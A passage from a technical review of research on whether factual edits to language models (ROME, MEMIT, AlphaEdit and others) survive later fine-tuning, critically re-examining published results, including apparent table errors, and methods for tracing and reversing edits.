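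The 26-point gap between ROME and one-layer fine-tuning is therefore better evidence that the method matters, since both edit early layers. The edits also seem to start out about equally strong. One-layer fine-tuning stops at a loss of 0.01, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.99 for the edit target, and ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL started above 0.99 on average. But one-layer fine-tuning was less precise than ROME in Meng and colleagues' tests, where it changed many answers about neighbouring subjects. Edits that affect neighbouring subjects more may be harder to remove, although two methods are too few to establish this.

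The ranking also depends on the fine-tuning data. In GPT-2 XL, MALMEN had the highest retention overall, while ROME and MEMIT had the lowest after fine-tuning on web text, sentiment classification and instructions. But after fine-tuning on factual statements, ROME had the highest retention.

Wen and Zhang also find that fewer edits survive with MEMIT than with ROME. They attribute this to MEMIT writing ten facts at once, which changes the model more than a single edit does. But MEMIT also changed six layers while ROME changed only one, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of edits.

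### More edits, larger losses

Cheng and colleagues varied the number of edits and found that larger MEMIT batches mostly had larger losses. As the number of zsRE edits rises from 100 to 1,000 and 10,000, the drop after LoRA training grows from 10.3 to 14.6 and 30.1 points on GPT-J, and from 21.6 to 34.3 and 42.3 points on GPT-2 XL.

Some results with AlphaEdit appear to be exceptions. On Llama 2, the score drops by 35.4 points with 100 edits, 42.8 with 1,000 and 38.3 with 10,000. GPT-2 XL also loses less with 10,000 edits than with 1,000. The models with 10,000 edits start from a lower score and fall to the unedited score or below it, so they have no more of the gain from editing to lose. Measured as a share of that gain, the loss on Llama 2 does grow with the number of edits. About 23% of the gain remains with 100 edits, 7% with 1,000 and none with 10,000.

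GPT-J with AlphaEdit on CounterFact is a better counterexample. After LoRA training, efficacy falls by one point with 100 edits, but rises by 1.35 points with 1,000 and by 0.29 with 10,000. But all of these scores are close to 100%, and under CounterFact's lenient rule a weakened edit can still count as a success.

The MEND results also show no larger drop in percentage points with more edits. Cheng and colleagues tested 1,000 and 10,000 edits and then trained with DoRA. On Llama 3.1, efficacy on zsRE fell by 18.7 points with 1,000 edits (from 82.15% to 63.44%) and by 17.6 points with 10,000 (from 62.17% to 44.55%). They write that fine-tuning removes a larger proportion of the edits as the number grows. The proportion lost did rise, from 23% to 28% of the starting score, but only because the starting score was lower while the drop was similar.

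There are two reasons to be careful with the MEND figures. First, the drops on zsRE are between 17.4 and 18.7 points for all four models and both batch sizes, which is strangely uniform when the drops for MEMIT and AlphaEdit after DoRA range from 0 to 66 points. Second, the datasets may be mislabelled. In the table, MEND works on zsRE but scores below 1% on CounterFact even before fine-tuning, while the text says that it performs badly on zsRE. Swapping the two headings would make the text and table agree. But then MEND would score near zero on zsRE, where unedited models get at least 23%, so a swap wouldn't fully explain the figures.

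Edits may be easier to lose when there are many of them partly because edits in a large batch are weaker from the start. Suresh and Hariharan applied up to 10,000 AlphaEdit edits in sequence, without any later fine-tuning, and tested the model after every 1,000. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and got worse after about 5,000. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit's efficacy on zsRE before fine-tuning was 97.18% with 100 edits but 62.34% with 10,000. When many edits in a batch fail, many of the others have probably only just succeeded, and a small change to the weights is enough to undo those.

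The size of the edited matrix limits how many facts it can store exactly. In GPT-2 XL, a key is a list of 6,400 numbers, so at most 6,400 keys can be linearly independent. With 10,000 edits, some keys must be linear combinations of others, and in general no single matrix can return the wanted value for every key. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 numbers, so 10,000 edits don't exceed its limit. This could help explain why GPT-J scores between 90% and 97% on zsRE with 10,000 edits, while GPT-2 XL scores about 62%. However, the limit explains why edits are weak before fine-tuning, and doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning will remove them.

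A more direct test would follow the same 100 facts in batches of different sizes. Cheng and colleagues report only the average for each whole batch, so some of the difference could come from the additional facts being harder to edit.

### Is GPT-J really steadier?

To compare models, Cheng and colleagues average the relative drop in efficacy on zsRE over both editing methods, all three batch sizes and all three kinds of training. The average drop is 15.93% for GPT-J, 39.92% for Llama 2 and 40.84% for GPT-2 XL. They conclude that GPT-J is the most stable of the three.

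The difference between GPT-J and Llama 2 comes almost entirely from full fine-tuning, where the average losses are 4.5% for GPT-J and 74.4% for Llama 2. Full fine-tuning seems to have damaged more than the edits in Llama 2, since accuracy on unrelated zsRE questions also fell, from 31.68% to 14.58%, in the model with 100 MEMIT edits. With LoRA alone, GPT-J and Llama 2 have similar average losses, about 22% and 25%, while GPT-2 XL still loses clearly more, about 45% (calculated from the scores in the table at the start of this section).

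That average understates Llama 2's losses because it includes the MEMIT runs, where its efficacy was already very low before fine-tuning. With AlphaEdit, which worked well on both models, GPT-J loses about 15% of its efficacy with 100 or 1,000 edits, while Llama 2 loses 38% and 46%. With 10,000 edits, the losses are almost equal (44% and 45%). GPT-J also has the largest relative loss of any LoRA or DoRA run on zsRE. After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits and DoRA training, its efficacy fell 66 points to 23.64%, about the level of an unedited model. GPT-J therefore seems to keep its edits better than Llama 2 with up to 1,000 edits, but not reliably with more.

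### Model size

Cheng and colleagues also claim that edits in larger models are more robust. GPT-2 XL, the smallest model, does lose the most. But Llama 2, with 6.7 billion weights, loses more on average than GPT-J, with 6.1 billion.

The size of the edited matrices fits the ranking better than the size of the whole model. Each MLP output matrix has about 67 million entries in GPT-J, 45 million in Llama 2 and 10 million in GPT-2 XL, which puts the models in the same order as the published averages. The match is loose, because Llama 2's matrices are more than four times as large as GPT-2 XL's, yet the two average losses differ by less than one percentage point. The models also differ in architecture and training data, and with only three models, many other properties would produce the same ranking.

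Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, should be a useful fourth case, but its MEMIT and AlphaEdit results are not credible as published. Cheng and colleagues write that it behaves much like Llama 2. According to their table, however, LoRA training costs it only 7.7 points with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on zsRE, against 42.8 points for Llama 2. The table also has more basic problems:

- The unedited model has two different zsRE scores, 51.10% and 57.62%, depending on which editing method it appears under.
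- One of the success rates is negative (−2.31%).
- Of the 48 scores after LoRA training, 44 end in ".12", when chance would produce about one or none.

Real measurements would not look like this, and the paper doesn't explain it. Until Cheng and colleagues publish corrected values, the Llama 3.1 results aren't evidence for or against an effect of size.

Wen and Zhang describe their results for Llama 3 8B as similar to those for GPT-2 XL, so their results give no evidence that edits survive better in a model five times as large. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because they trained Llama 3 on ten times as many examples and to a lower loss.

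Neither study tested a model with more than 8 billion weights, and no comparable test on a larger language model seems to have been published as of October 2026, so how well edits survive in the much larger models now in use is unknown. The editing methods also don't always work on smaller recent models. Suresh and Hariharan tried AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5, Phi-3 and Gemma 2 and found that its advantage did not carry over uniformly. They attribute this to assumptions about model architecture that hold for the older models but not for the newer ones. Phi-3, for instance, merges MLP matrices that Llama models keep separate.

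## How the training method and data affect survival

Full fine-tuning removes more edits on average than LoRA or DoRA, according to the first version of *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Across GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, the average relative drop in zsRE efficacy was 38.10% for full fine-tuning, 28.71% for LoRA and 29.88% for DoRA. But the most damaging method differs between models. The table gives the averages for each model, recalculated from the individual efficacy scores because some of the published averages for LoRA and DoRA are wrong.

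| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 4.5% | 21.7% | 24.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | 35.4% | 44.8% | 42.3% |
| Llama 2 | 74.4% | 25.0% | 19.8% |
| Average | 38.1% | 30.5% | 28.7% |

### Why full fine-tuning looks so different in each model

Full fine-tuning removes the fewest edits from GPT-J and by far the most from Llama 2. The GPT-2 XL figure combines opposite results for the two editing methods. After full fine-tuning, MEMIT's efficacy rises slightly at all three batch sizes, while AlphaEdit's falls by 65% to 81%, to between 18% and 25%. It would be strange for the same training to strengthen one method's edits and erase nearly all of the other's. The AlphaEdit run with 100 edits also has scores that exactly match those of an unedited model. If the other two AlphaEdit runs contain the same mistake, full fine-tuning did no measurable harm to edits in GPT-2 XL.

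The Llama 2 figure includes much more than lost edits. With 1,000 MEMIT edits, efficacy falls from 51.38% to 10.22% after fine-tuning, a loss of 80%. But unedited Llama 2 already scores 45.61%, so editing had added less than 6 points, and fine-tuning then removed 41. Most of the loss is therefore in answers the model could give before editing. A copy fine-tuned without edits would normally show how much of the drop is general damage. However, the published zsRE scores for that copy of Llama 2 are the same as GPT-J's on all three measures (22.67%, 23.50% and 25.93%), so at least one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

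The three training methods also improved the models by different amounts. On the eight commonsense benchmarks, unedited GPT-J scores 11.56% before fine-tuning, 37.41% after full fine-tuning, 64.24% after LoRA and 67.87% after DoRA. The methods that improved GPT-J more also removed more edits, so full fine-tuning may have removed the fewest only because it improved the model so little. Llama 2 is an exception, since full fine-tuning improved it less than LoRA did but removed more edits.

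Editing can also affect how much a model learns. In 122 of 144 comparisons, the edited model did worse on the benchmarks after fine-tuning than the copy fine-tuned without edits. The gap was largest for Llama 2 with 100 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact, which scored 36.11% after LoRA training, compared with 79.87% without edits. Even this poorly trained model lost many of its edits, with efficacy falling from 100% to 66%. A fair comparison of training methods would stop every run at the same benchmark score, much as Wen and Zhang stop theirs at a fixed loss or accuracy.

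### LoRA against DoRA

In Cheng and colleagues' data, LoRA appears to damage edits slightly more than DoRA, with average efficacy losses of 30.5% and 28.7%. They report the opposite, but they appear to have swapped the two column headings in their table of averages. For GPT-J with 100 MEMIT edits, for example, LoRA lowers efficacy by 10.38% of its starting value, but the table lists that figure under DoRA. The averages given here reverse the swap and correct two wrong entries.

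That order isn't reliable either. DoRA's average includes two runs with no loss at all, from GPT-J and Llama 2 with 100 AlphaEdit edits. In both, the scores on edited prompts, paraphrases and unrelated questions are identical to those before training, to two decimal places. Someone probably copied the scores from before training into the wrong column. Without these two settings, DoRA does slightly more damage than LoRA (31.6% against 30.1%). But this depends on a single run, GPT-J with 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, whose efficacy supposedly fell by 66 points without a single edit flipping. Without that one as well, the averages are 28.3% for LoRA and 27.9% for DoRA.

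In 12 of the 15 remaining comparisons, efficacy after LoRA is within two points of efficacy after DoRA. The two methods therefore probably remove about the same share of edits, at least with the settings used here. The paper lists only one LoRA setting, a rank of 8 with the adapter's update multiplied by 2, so its results can't show whether a larger adapter would remove more edits.

### Learning rate and length of training

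The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Wen and Zhang used AdamW, a common optimiser, with a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for web text and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the other three tasks. Cheng and colleagues also used AdamW and report rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, with two to three passes through the data and 64 examples per step, but they don't say which rate or number of passes went with which model or training method.

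Settings within that range allow very different amounts of weight change. AdamW usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so multiplying the rate by the number of steps gives a rough ceiling on how far any weight can move. The 170,000 commonsense questions make about 2,656 steps per pass. Two passes at the lowest rate give a ceiling of 0.05, and three passes at the highest give 0.40, more than seven times as much. In Wen and Zhang's web-text training, two passes make about 470 steps, for a ceiling of 0.02. Weights actually move much less than this because many steps cancel out, but the calculation shows that two runs both called "fine-tuning" can affect an edit very differently.

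The same learning rate can also have different effects in full fine-tuning and LoRA. LoRA applies it to the adapter's two matrices rather than their product, so a rate that is low for full fine-tuning may be high for LoRA, or vice versa. Without the learning rate for each run, readers can't tell how much of the difference between the two comes from the method itself.

Neither study isolates the effect of the learning rate. Wen and Zhang change it only when they also change the training data. Their stopping rule adds another confound, because a model trained at a lower rate usually needs more steps to reach the same threshold. A proper test would train copies of one edited model on the same data at several rates, once for a fixed number of steps and once to a fixed loss. The fixed-step runs would show whether a higher rate removes more edits, and the fixed-loss runs would show whether it still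 does when every copy has learned the same amount. No such test on edited language models seems to have been published as of October 2026.

There is slightly more evidence on the duration of fine-tuning. When Wen and Zhang trained ROME-edited models on web text, the probability of the edit targets fell quickly and then levelled off. Halving a long run may therefore preserve few additional edits, although they show this pattern for only one editing method and one dataset.

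### Four kinds of training data

In Wen and Zhang's tests on GPT-2 XL, ROME was the best method at preserving edits when the later training data consisted of factual statements, but one of the worst with other data. MALMEN's edits, by contrast, lasted about as well as the unedited control facts after training on web text, film reviews or instructions. After training on factual statements, they lasted less well than the control facts, and edits made by one-layer fine-tuning also lasted poorly.

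The model still recalled about 80% of the control facts after fine-tuning on each of the four tasks, so the differences between tasks are specific to the edits rather than the result of some tasks damaging all factual recall more than others.

Wen and Zhang suspect that format is the reason. ROME computes its edit from a short sentence such as "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by Apple", and the 3,000 factual statements have exactly this form. They think ROME teaches the model to handle facts in that format, and that further training in the same format helps preserve them.

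The experiment can't confirm this, because the tasks differ in more than format. The factual statements are a small dataset, and a model could reach the 70% accuracy threshold at the first check, after 20 steps. One pass through the web text takes more than 230 steps, at two and a half times the learning rate. ROME's edits may have survived training on the factual statements because that training changed the weights less. Wen and Zhang don't report how many steps each run took, so readers can't check this.

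Shorter training would not explain why MALMEN and one-layer fine-tuning did worse on the same statements, though, and neither does the depth of the edits, since these two methods edit opposite ends of the model. Both methods build their edits from gradients, the same signal that ordinary training uses. One guess, which nobody has tested, is therefore that training on thousands of similar sentences pushes on the same directions in the weights and overwrites the edit.

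A cleaner experiment would rewrite the same 3,000 facts as running prose and as questions, then train on each version at the same rate until the model knows the same number of them. It should also include facts the model already knows, because training on those might be less harmful. Wen and Zhang used only statements the model had got wrong, so all of this training pushed it to change its answers to prompts that look like the edited ones.

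For the film-review task, Wen and Zhang add a new output layer that classifies each review as positive or negative. This training doesn't involve predicting words, so it can't directly teach the model to prefer "Intel" or "Microsoft" to "Apple". ROME's edits still did poorly, so an edit can evidently be lost even when the training data contains no competing answer.

### Commonsense questions and HotpotQA

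Cheng and colleagues also compared training on two sets of questions. GPT-J with 100 MEMIT edits from zsRE had an efficacy of 99.07% before training. Efficacy fell to 89.87% after DoRA training on the commonsense questions and to 75.56% after training on HotpotQA, a drop about two and a half times as large. HotpotQA did more damage in five of their six comparisons of this kind and less in the other.

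The commonsense tasks are multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, so the model mostly learns to choose among given answers. HotpotQA questions need a short free-text answer, often a name, as do the questions used for zsRE edits. Fine-tuning on HotpotQA did more harm to the edits even though its format is closer to theirs, whereas Wen and Zhang found that ROME's edits lasted best when the training data was similar to them. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the editing methods and models differ, but they show that training data in a similar format doesn't always protect edits.

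Format may not explain the larger loss with HotpotQA. Its multi-fact questions are also longer, and they come from Wikipedia, like the facts in zsRE, so some of the training questions could mention edited subjects. This overlap is an unlikely reason for the larger loss, because the edit targets in zsRE are true and such questions would be more likely to support an edit than to contradict it.

### What it means for training data to overlap with an edit

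Training data can be close to an edited fact in several ways, and researchers have tested only one of them with any care.

- **Same format.** The data contains other facts, phrased like the edit. Wen and Zhang's factual statements are the main test, and the effect depended on the editing method.
- **Same subject.** The data mentions the edited subject without the edited fact, as a review of a Windows Mobile phone might. This could plausibly change the key that the model computes for the subject. Wen and Zhang removed such texts, so their results say nothing about it.
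- **Contradictory content.** The data states the old answer, for example that Microsoft developed Windows Mobile. One would expect this to remove an edit faster than unrelated text does, but Wen and Zhang filtered out these texts as well.

This filtering makes the experiments less like ordinary practice. A company that edits a model to correct a fact about one of its products, then fine-tunes it on company documents, will probably have many texts that mention the product and some that repeat the outdated fact. Losses measured on unrelated data may therefore underestimate the loss in such cases, or overestimate it if most of the documents state the corrected fact.

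The filter probably also left the web text with a larger share of short texts than the web as a whole. It removed texts containing certain words, including ordinary ones such as "developed", and long texts are more likely to contain at least one of them. It is unknown whether this matters for edits.

### A check on image models

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, ran a similar comparison on text-to-image models. Their study isn't fully independent of Cheng and colleagues', since Zhixue Zhao co-authored both.

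The researchers used two editing methods. ReFACT changes what a name or object refers to, so that "the Prince of Wales" produces a picture of William instead of Charles III. UCE makes the mix of men and women shown for a profession more even, or removes violence and nudity. The researchers then trained the edited models on 1,220 captioned pictures in the style of the Naruto manga, using full fine-tuning, LoRA or DoRA. They also tried DreamBooth, which teaches a model one particular object from a few photographs.

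He and colleagues conclude that DoRA removes edits most aggressively, followed by LoRA and DreamBooth, but their measurements don't support this ranking very well. For the gender edits, they generated 30 images for each of six professions. The average change in score after training was 0.115 for each of full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA, and 0.057 for DreamBooth. They define the score as the distance from an equal split, but they count a fall from 0.53 to 0.24 for teachers as the largest loss, which makes sense only if the score is the share of one gender. If it is, two independent samples of 30 images would differ by about 0.10 on average even if training had changed nothing.

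The results for unsafe content are easier to interpret because they include a control that was fine-tuned without editing. Human raters judged one Stable Diffusion 1.4 image for each of 50 prompts, and the model's built-in filter blocked some of the images. Each cell gives the unedited copy's number before the slash and the edited copy's after it.

| Fine-tuning | Safe | Unsafe | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
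| None | 28 / 36 | 10 / 2 | 8 / 7 |
| Full | 29 / 39 | 8 / 8 | 10 / 0 |
| LoRA | 26 / 31 | 14 / 11 | 4 / 4 |
| DoRA | 34 / 42 | 6 / 5 | 10 / 0 |

The raters could not decide on the remaining images. After training with any of the three methods, the edit has almost no effect on the number of visibly unsafe images. It still adds eight safe images after DoRA, the same as before training, but only five after LoRA. The two counts differ mainly because the filter no longer blocked any images from the edited copies after full fine-tuning and DoRA. Neither count is precise with so few images, but neither shows DoRA to be the most destructive method.

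The best evidence that fewer edits survive DoRA than LoRA comes from the ReFACT edits in Stable Diffusion 1.4. There, 82% to 84% of edits to objects' appearance still worked after LoRA training, and 75% to 82% after DoRA. The gap shrinks from 9 points at rank 4 to 2 points at rank 16 because more edits survive DoRA training as its rank increases. If larger adapters overwrote more, fewer edits would survive at higher ranks. In the larger SDXL model, more role edits still worked after DoRA than after LoRA at every rank (41% to 49%, against 28% to 36%), so which method preserves more edits depends on the model here too.

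He and colleagues recommend UCE for edits that need to last, but they report that ReFACT's edits were less sensitive to fine-tuning than UCE's gender edits. They used the two methods for different tasks, so the study can't show which is more durable.

He et al. write that DreamBooth stores the new object in an added word and freezes all the model's existing weights. If that is right, fine-tuning never changed the edited weights, which would explain DreamBooth's good result. They trained DoRA, but not LoRA, with Prodigy, an optimiser that adjusts its own learning rate, and they suggest that the rising rate made DoRA more likely to override earlier edits. Without a LoRA run that uses the same optimiser, any extra loss of edits could be due mostly to the learning rate rather than to DoRA.

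## What the model says as an edit fades

Comparing efficacy before and after fine-tuning measures only how many edits fail. Wen and Zhang tracked how fast the Windows Mobile edit failed, and what GPT-2 XL answered instead, while the model trained on unrelated web text. The table lists the model's three most likely next words, with their probabilities.

| Stage | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
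| Before the edit | Microsoft 0.258 | Nokia 0.201 | the 0.107 |
| After the edit | Apple 0.992 | Nokia 0.004 | Google 0.001 |
| 0.4 passes | Apple 0.297 | Intel 0.179 | Nokia 0.004 |
| 0.8 passes | Intel 0.183 | Apple 0.126 | IBM 0.056 |
| 1.2 passes | Intel 0.170 | Nokia 0.051 | Apple 0.049 |
| 1.6 passes | Intel 0.254 | Nokia 0.210 | Google 0.106 |
| 2 passes | Intel 0.247 | Nokia 0.147 | Google 0.080 |

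One pass through this text takes about 234 training steps. Despite starting at 0.992, Apple therefore lost 70% of its probability in the first 94 steps and fell behind Intel within 188.

More of the change came early than the probabilities suggest. A language model computes a score for each word and converts the scores into probabilities, so when a word's probability is near 1, its score can drop a long way before the probability moves much. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), correct for this. Apple's log-odds fell by 5.7 over the first 0.4 passes, from 4.8 to −0.9, but by only about 1 over each of the next two intervals of the same length.

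Apple then drops out of the top three, but its probability may not have kept falling. The third word at 1.6 passes has a probability of 0.106, so Apple's could have been anything up to that, even above its earlier 0.049. Microsoft never reappears in the table, but its probability after two passes could have been as high as 0.08, nearly a third of its original value. Nokia's 0.004 after 0.4 passes is probably a mistake, because the remaining probability of 0.52 would have to be spread over at least 130 even less likely words. Someone may have copied the number from the row above, which has the same value.

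### Why Nokia came back and Microsoft didn't

Nokia was the second-ranked answer before the edit, at 0.201, and had recovered to 0.210 by 1.6 passes. Training had by then undone the edit's effect on Nokia, but not on the other leading answer.

Part of the reason may be that the edit lowered Microsoft's probability more than Nokia's. Nokia's fell to about 1/50 of its value before the edit, and Microsoft's to less than 1/250. If the edit had raised Apple's probability by lowering those of all other words in proportion, both would have fallen by the same factor.

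The training data may also have made the model less likely to answer "Microsoft", the old answer. Wen and Zhang's filter kept Microsoft out of the web text, while other technology companies presumably still appeared. This probably makes the old answer less likely to return than in ordinary fine-tuning. But the filter alone doesn't usually make a model forget an answer, since the model still recalled most of the control facts, which the filter also covered.

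### The average over 50 edits

To see whether this case is typical, Wen and Zhang sorted the model's possible first words into the edit target, the true answer, related terms and everything else. A related term belongs to the same category as the answer but changes the meaning of the sentence, as "violin" does in place of "piano". On average over 50 ROME edits, the probability of the edit target starts above 0.99, falls quickly and then levels off. The probability of related terms rises quickly and then levels off, while the true answer stays unlikely. The Windows Mobile edit follows the same pattern.

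The average can plateau without every edit levelling off. An average of 0.4 could come from 50 targets all near 0.4, or from 20 still near 1 and 30 near 0. In the second case, the plateau would consist of a group of durable edits, and it would be useful to know what they have in common.

Neither the single case nor the average gives a general decay rate, because both come from one model, one editing method, one dataset and one learning rate. Passes through the data also aren't a standard unit, since 0.4 passes are 94 steps here but about 1,060 in the commonsense training that Cheng and colleagues used. MALMEN's edits lasted about as well as the control facts on the same web text, so they can't follow the same curve as ROME's. Wen and Zhang write that the true answer rarely returns with any of three editing methods, but they show the curves only for ROME.

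### Return, replacement and unrelated output

People often call the loss of an edit "reversion", but the model may return to its original answer, give a related one, or output something unrelated. The difference matters for corrections as well as for planted edits. If a developer has corrected an outdated fact, the original answer brings back the old mistake, a related answer is a new mistake that nobody has checked for, and unrelated output is easy to notice.

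Cheng and colleagues inspected individual edits by hand and sorted them into four groups. Stable edits work both before and after fine-tuning, erased edits only before, emergent edits only after, and impossible edits at neither point. These are most of their examples:

| Group | Prompt asks for | Original answer | Edit target | After editing | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Toko Yasuda's instrument | guitar | piano | piano | piano |
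| Stable | Religion of Edwin of Northumbria | Christianity | Islam | Islam | Islam |
| Erased | Origin of *Savdhaan India @ 11* | India | Poland | Poland | India |
| Erased | Where Laurent Cars worked | Paris | Philadelphia | Philadelphia | London |
| Erased | Family of Ramalinaceae | Lamiales | Lecanorales | Lecanorales | Ramalinaceae |
| Emergent | Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue | French | English | United States | English |
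| Emergent | Native language of Symeon of Polotsk | Russian | French | Russian | French |
| Impossible | Gemma Bosini's voice type | singer | soprano | Au-natural | Au-natural |

Only one of the three erased edits returned to the original answer, and it's a weak example because the programme's title contains the word "India", so the model could give that answer without recalling anything about the programme. The Laurent Cars edit is a clear replacement, from one large city to another. The Ramalinaceae edit is harder to classify, because the model only repeats the name in the question. Ramalinaceae is a family of lichen-forming fungi, and the original answer, Lamiales, is an order of flowering plants, so returning to it would also have been wrong.

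The paper gives no counts for the four groups, but the CounterFact scores provide some indirect evidence. After full fine-tuning, Llama 2 mostly scored just under 50%, whereas a return of the old answers would produce roughly 20%. It scored lower, at 37.90%, when LoRA training followed 10,000 AlphaEdit edits. The old answer was then at least as likely as the edit target for 62% of the facts, up from 13% before training. So in some runs old answers become more likely relative to the edit targets, although this doesn't show that they became the model's top answer.

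### Do common words last longer?

Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits last longer when the target is a frequent word. Their stable edits have targets such as "English", "Islam" and "piano", while "Lecanorales" was lost. They also note that the model often replaces an erased target with a more frequent word of a similar kind, such as "London".

The idea is plausible, but these examples are poor evidence for it. "Poland" and "Philadelphia" are not rare words, and both were lost. "Lecanorales" differs from "piano" in more than frequency, since it comes from zsRE, which has the stricter test, and is probably several tokens long. The paper doesn't report word frequencies or survival rates for common and rare targets.

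A more serious problem is that an edit with a common target can look stable after it has disappeared. Suppose fine-tuning completely erases the edit for Danielle Darrieux, and the model gives its most common answer to questions about someone's mother tongue. That answer could well be "English", which is also the edit target, so the edit would count as stable. An answer of "English" from the copy that Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned without edits would reveal this, but they don't list that copy's answers. A better test would give the same subjects either a common or a rare target of equal length, such as two languages, and compare how often the edited model gives each kind of target after subtracting how often the unedited copy does.

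### Edits that start working after training

The paper lists Danielle Darrieux twice, once as a stable edit and once as an emergent one. The two entries presumably come from different runs, so these groups describe what happened to an edit in one run rather than a fixed property of the fact.

Cheng and colleagues attribute emergent edits to conflicts between edits in the same batch. One edit makes "English" more likely for Darrieux, while another, meant to install "Russian" for someone else, makes "English" less likely as a side effect. The first edit therefore fails until fine-tuning erases the conflicting one.

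This explanation needs an extra assumption. Let b be the lead, in score, that the old answer has over the target in the unedited model. Let o be what the edit itself adds to the target, and s what the other edits take away. The target's lead after editing is then −b + o − s, which is negative because the edit fails. If fine-tuning weakens all edits equally, to a share λ of their original strength, the lead becomes

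−b + λ(o − s)

If all the edits weaken by the same proportion, the lead lies between −b and its value just after editing. Both are negative, so the edit still fails. For example, with b = 2, o = 4 and s = 3, the lead is −1 after editing and −1.5 once all edits are at half strength. The edit succeeds only if the conflicting edits weaken much more than it does. If o falls to 3 and s to 0.5, the lead is +0.5. This could happen, but Cheng and colleagues don't show that it did.

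Fine-tuning could also change b by making "English" a more likely answer to such prompts in general, which could happen without any conflict between edits. Before fine-tuning, the model answered "United States", which isn't a language, so training may just have restored its ability to answer with the right kind of word. Applying the Darrieux edit alone would help to decide, because if it still fails, a conflict with the rest of the batch can't be the reason.

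### Deleted or only outranked?

If a model stops giving the edited answer after LoRA training, the edit is still intact in the frozen weights, but the adapter overrides its effect on the output. After full fine-tuning, the model's answers alone can't show whether the edit is gone or another answer has just become more likely.

Two papers looked for traces of edits and original facts in the weights. Their main experiments test models right after editing, not after fine-tuning, so they offer only indirect evidence about what a model says as an edit fades. The two papers also share two authors with Cheng and colleagues.

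Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to recover the edit target from the edited matrix without knowing the prompt. They fed the model five meaningless new tokens and trained some of its other weights so that it would output the target, using 600 different edited matrices. On new ROME edits, this method gave the right target 99% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 96% in Llama 3 8B. On AlphaEdit edits, it was right less than 3% of the time. They think this is because AlphaEdit leaves the target less dominant in the weights.

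They also tried to remove edits using singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size. A ROME update also has rank one, and in GPT-2 XL the largest component of the edited matrix points in almost the same direction as the update (cosine similarity 0.98). Deleting that component restored the original output for 87% of edits, and deleting the top 11 restored it for 94.5%. In Llama 3, deleting 15 components restored it for 80%. For AlphaEdit, the best result in GPT-2 XL was 81%, which required deleting 475 components.

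These figures probably overstate how many facts came back, because the test compares only the next token. Unedited Llama 3 continues "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets". After the removal of an edit, it continues with "for the New York Jets", which counts as restored because the first word matches. Even by this lenient test, about 14% of the Llama 3 outputs matched neither the original nor the edit, so a method that targets the edit directly still doesn't always bring the old answer back.

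Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tried to recover the original facts. They trained a single mask that sets some entries of an edited matrix to zero, and used the same mask for 3,000 different edits. The training rewarded masks that made the original answer more likely than the edit target, zeroed few entries and kept the model's other behaviour close to the original. On edits it had not been trained on in GPT-2 XL, the mask zeroed 10% of the entries and made the original answer more likely than the target again for 82% of ROME edits, compared with 0.2% without the mask. For MEMIT the figure was 74%.

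The mask contains no information about the new facts, so the original answers must come from the rest of the model. This is not very surprising, because subtracting ROME's update from the one layer it changed would restore every fact exactly. The new finding is that one mask works for many edits. Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits suppress old facts rather than overwrite them, by creating a strong signal that later attention layers give too much weight.

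This conflicts with Wen and Zhang, who take the absence of the true answer after fine-tuning as a sign that ROME erases old knowledge. The mask results make that unlikely, at least right after the edit. But even if a specially trained mask can recover an old fact, the fact won't necessarily return on its own. There is no reason to expect training on unrelated text to move the weights back to their values before the edit, and it can weaken "Apple" without restoring "Microsoft".

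A simple measurement would show how much of an edit remains after full fine-tuning. Let W be the matrix before the edit, U the change the edit made and W″ the matrix after fine-tuning. Then

r = ⟨W″ − W, U⟩ / ⟨U, U⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries of two matrices and adds up the results. If r is close to 1 and the model still gives the wrong answer, the edit is intact in its own layer and changes elsewhere have made it ineffective. If r is close to 0, training has removed it. Nobody seems to have published this measurement for fine-tuned language models, although anyone with the three sets of weights could compute it in seconds.

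## Why training on unrelated data removes edits

Web text and film reviews don't contradict a false statement about Windows Mobile, and the training loss has no term for that statement. Training must therefore remove the edit as a side effect of weight changes that reduce the loss on other text. Simple algebra shows how such side effects can add up, but their causes in real models are less clear. Researchers have proposed four, and nobody seems to have tested any of them directly.

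### What the edited layer returns after training

Take one edited layer, whose matrix W' returns the value v∗ for the key k∗. Fine-tuning changes the matrix by some amount D (with LoRA, D is the adapter's product BA). It also changes the layers below, which shifts the subject's key by some vector δ. The layer now returns

(W' + D)(k∗ + δ) = v∗ + Dk∗ + W'δ + Dδ

Dk∗ is the change in the output if only the matrix changes, and W'δ is the change if only the key shifts. Dδ comes from the two changes together and is negligible when both are small.

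In the two-by-two example, the edited matrix W' has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). For the key (1, 0), it returns (0, 2), where the unedited matrix returned (1, 0). Suppose the first number in each output is the score of the old object and the second is the score of the edit target. Each stage of training adds a matrix with the rows (0.3, 0) and (−0.4, 0) to W' and shifts the key by (−0.2, 0).

| Stage | Dk∗ | W'δ | Dδ | Output | Target's lead |
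|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 2.00 |
| 1 | (0.3, −0.4) | (0, −0.4) | (−0.06, 0.08) | (0.24, 1.28) | 1.04 |
| 2 | (0.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) | (−0.24, 0.32) | (0.36, 0.72) | 0.36 |
| 3 | (0.9, −1.2) | (0, −1.2) | (−0.54, 0.72) | (0.36, 0.32) | −0.04 |

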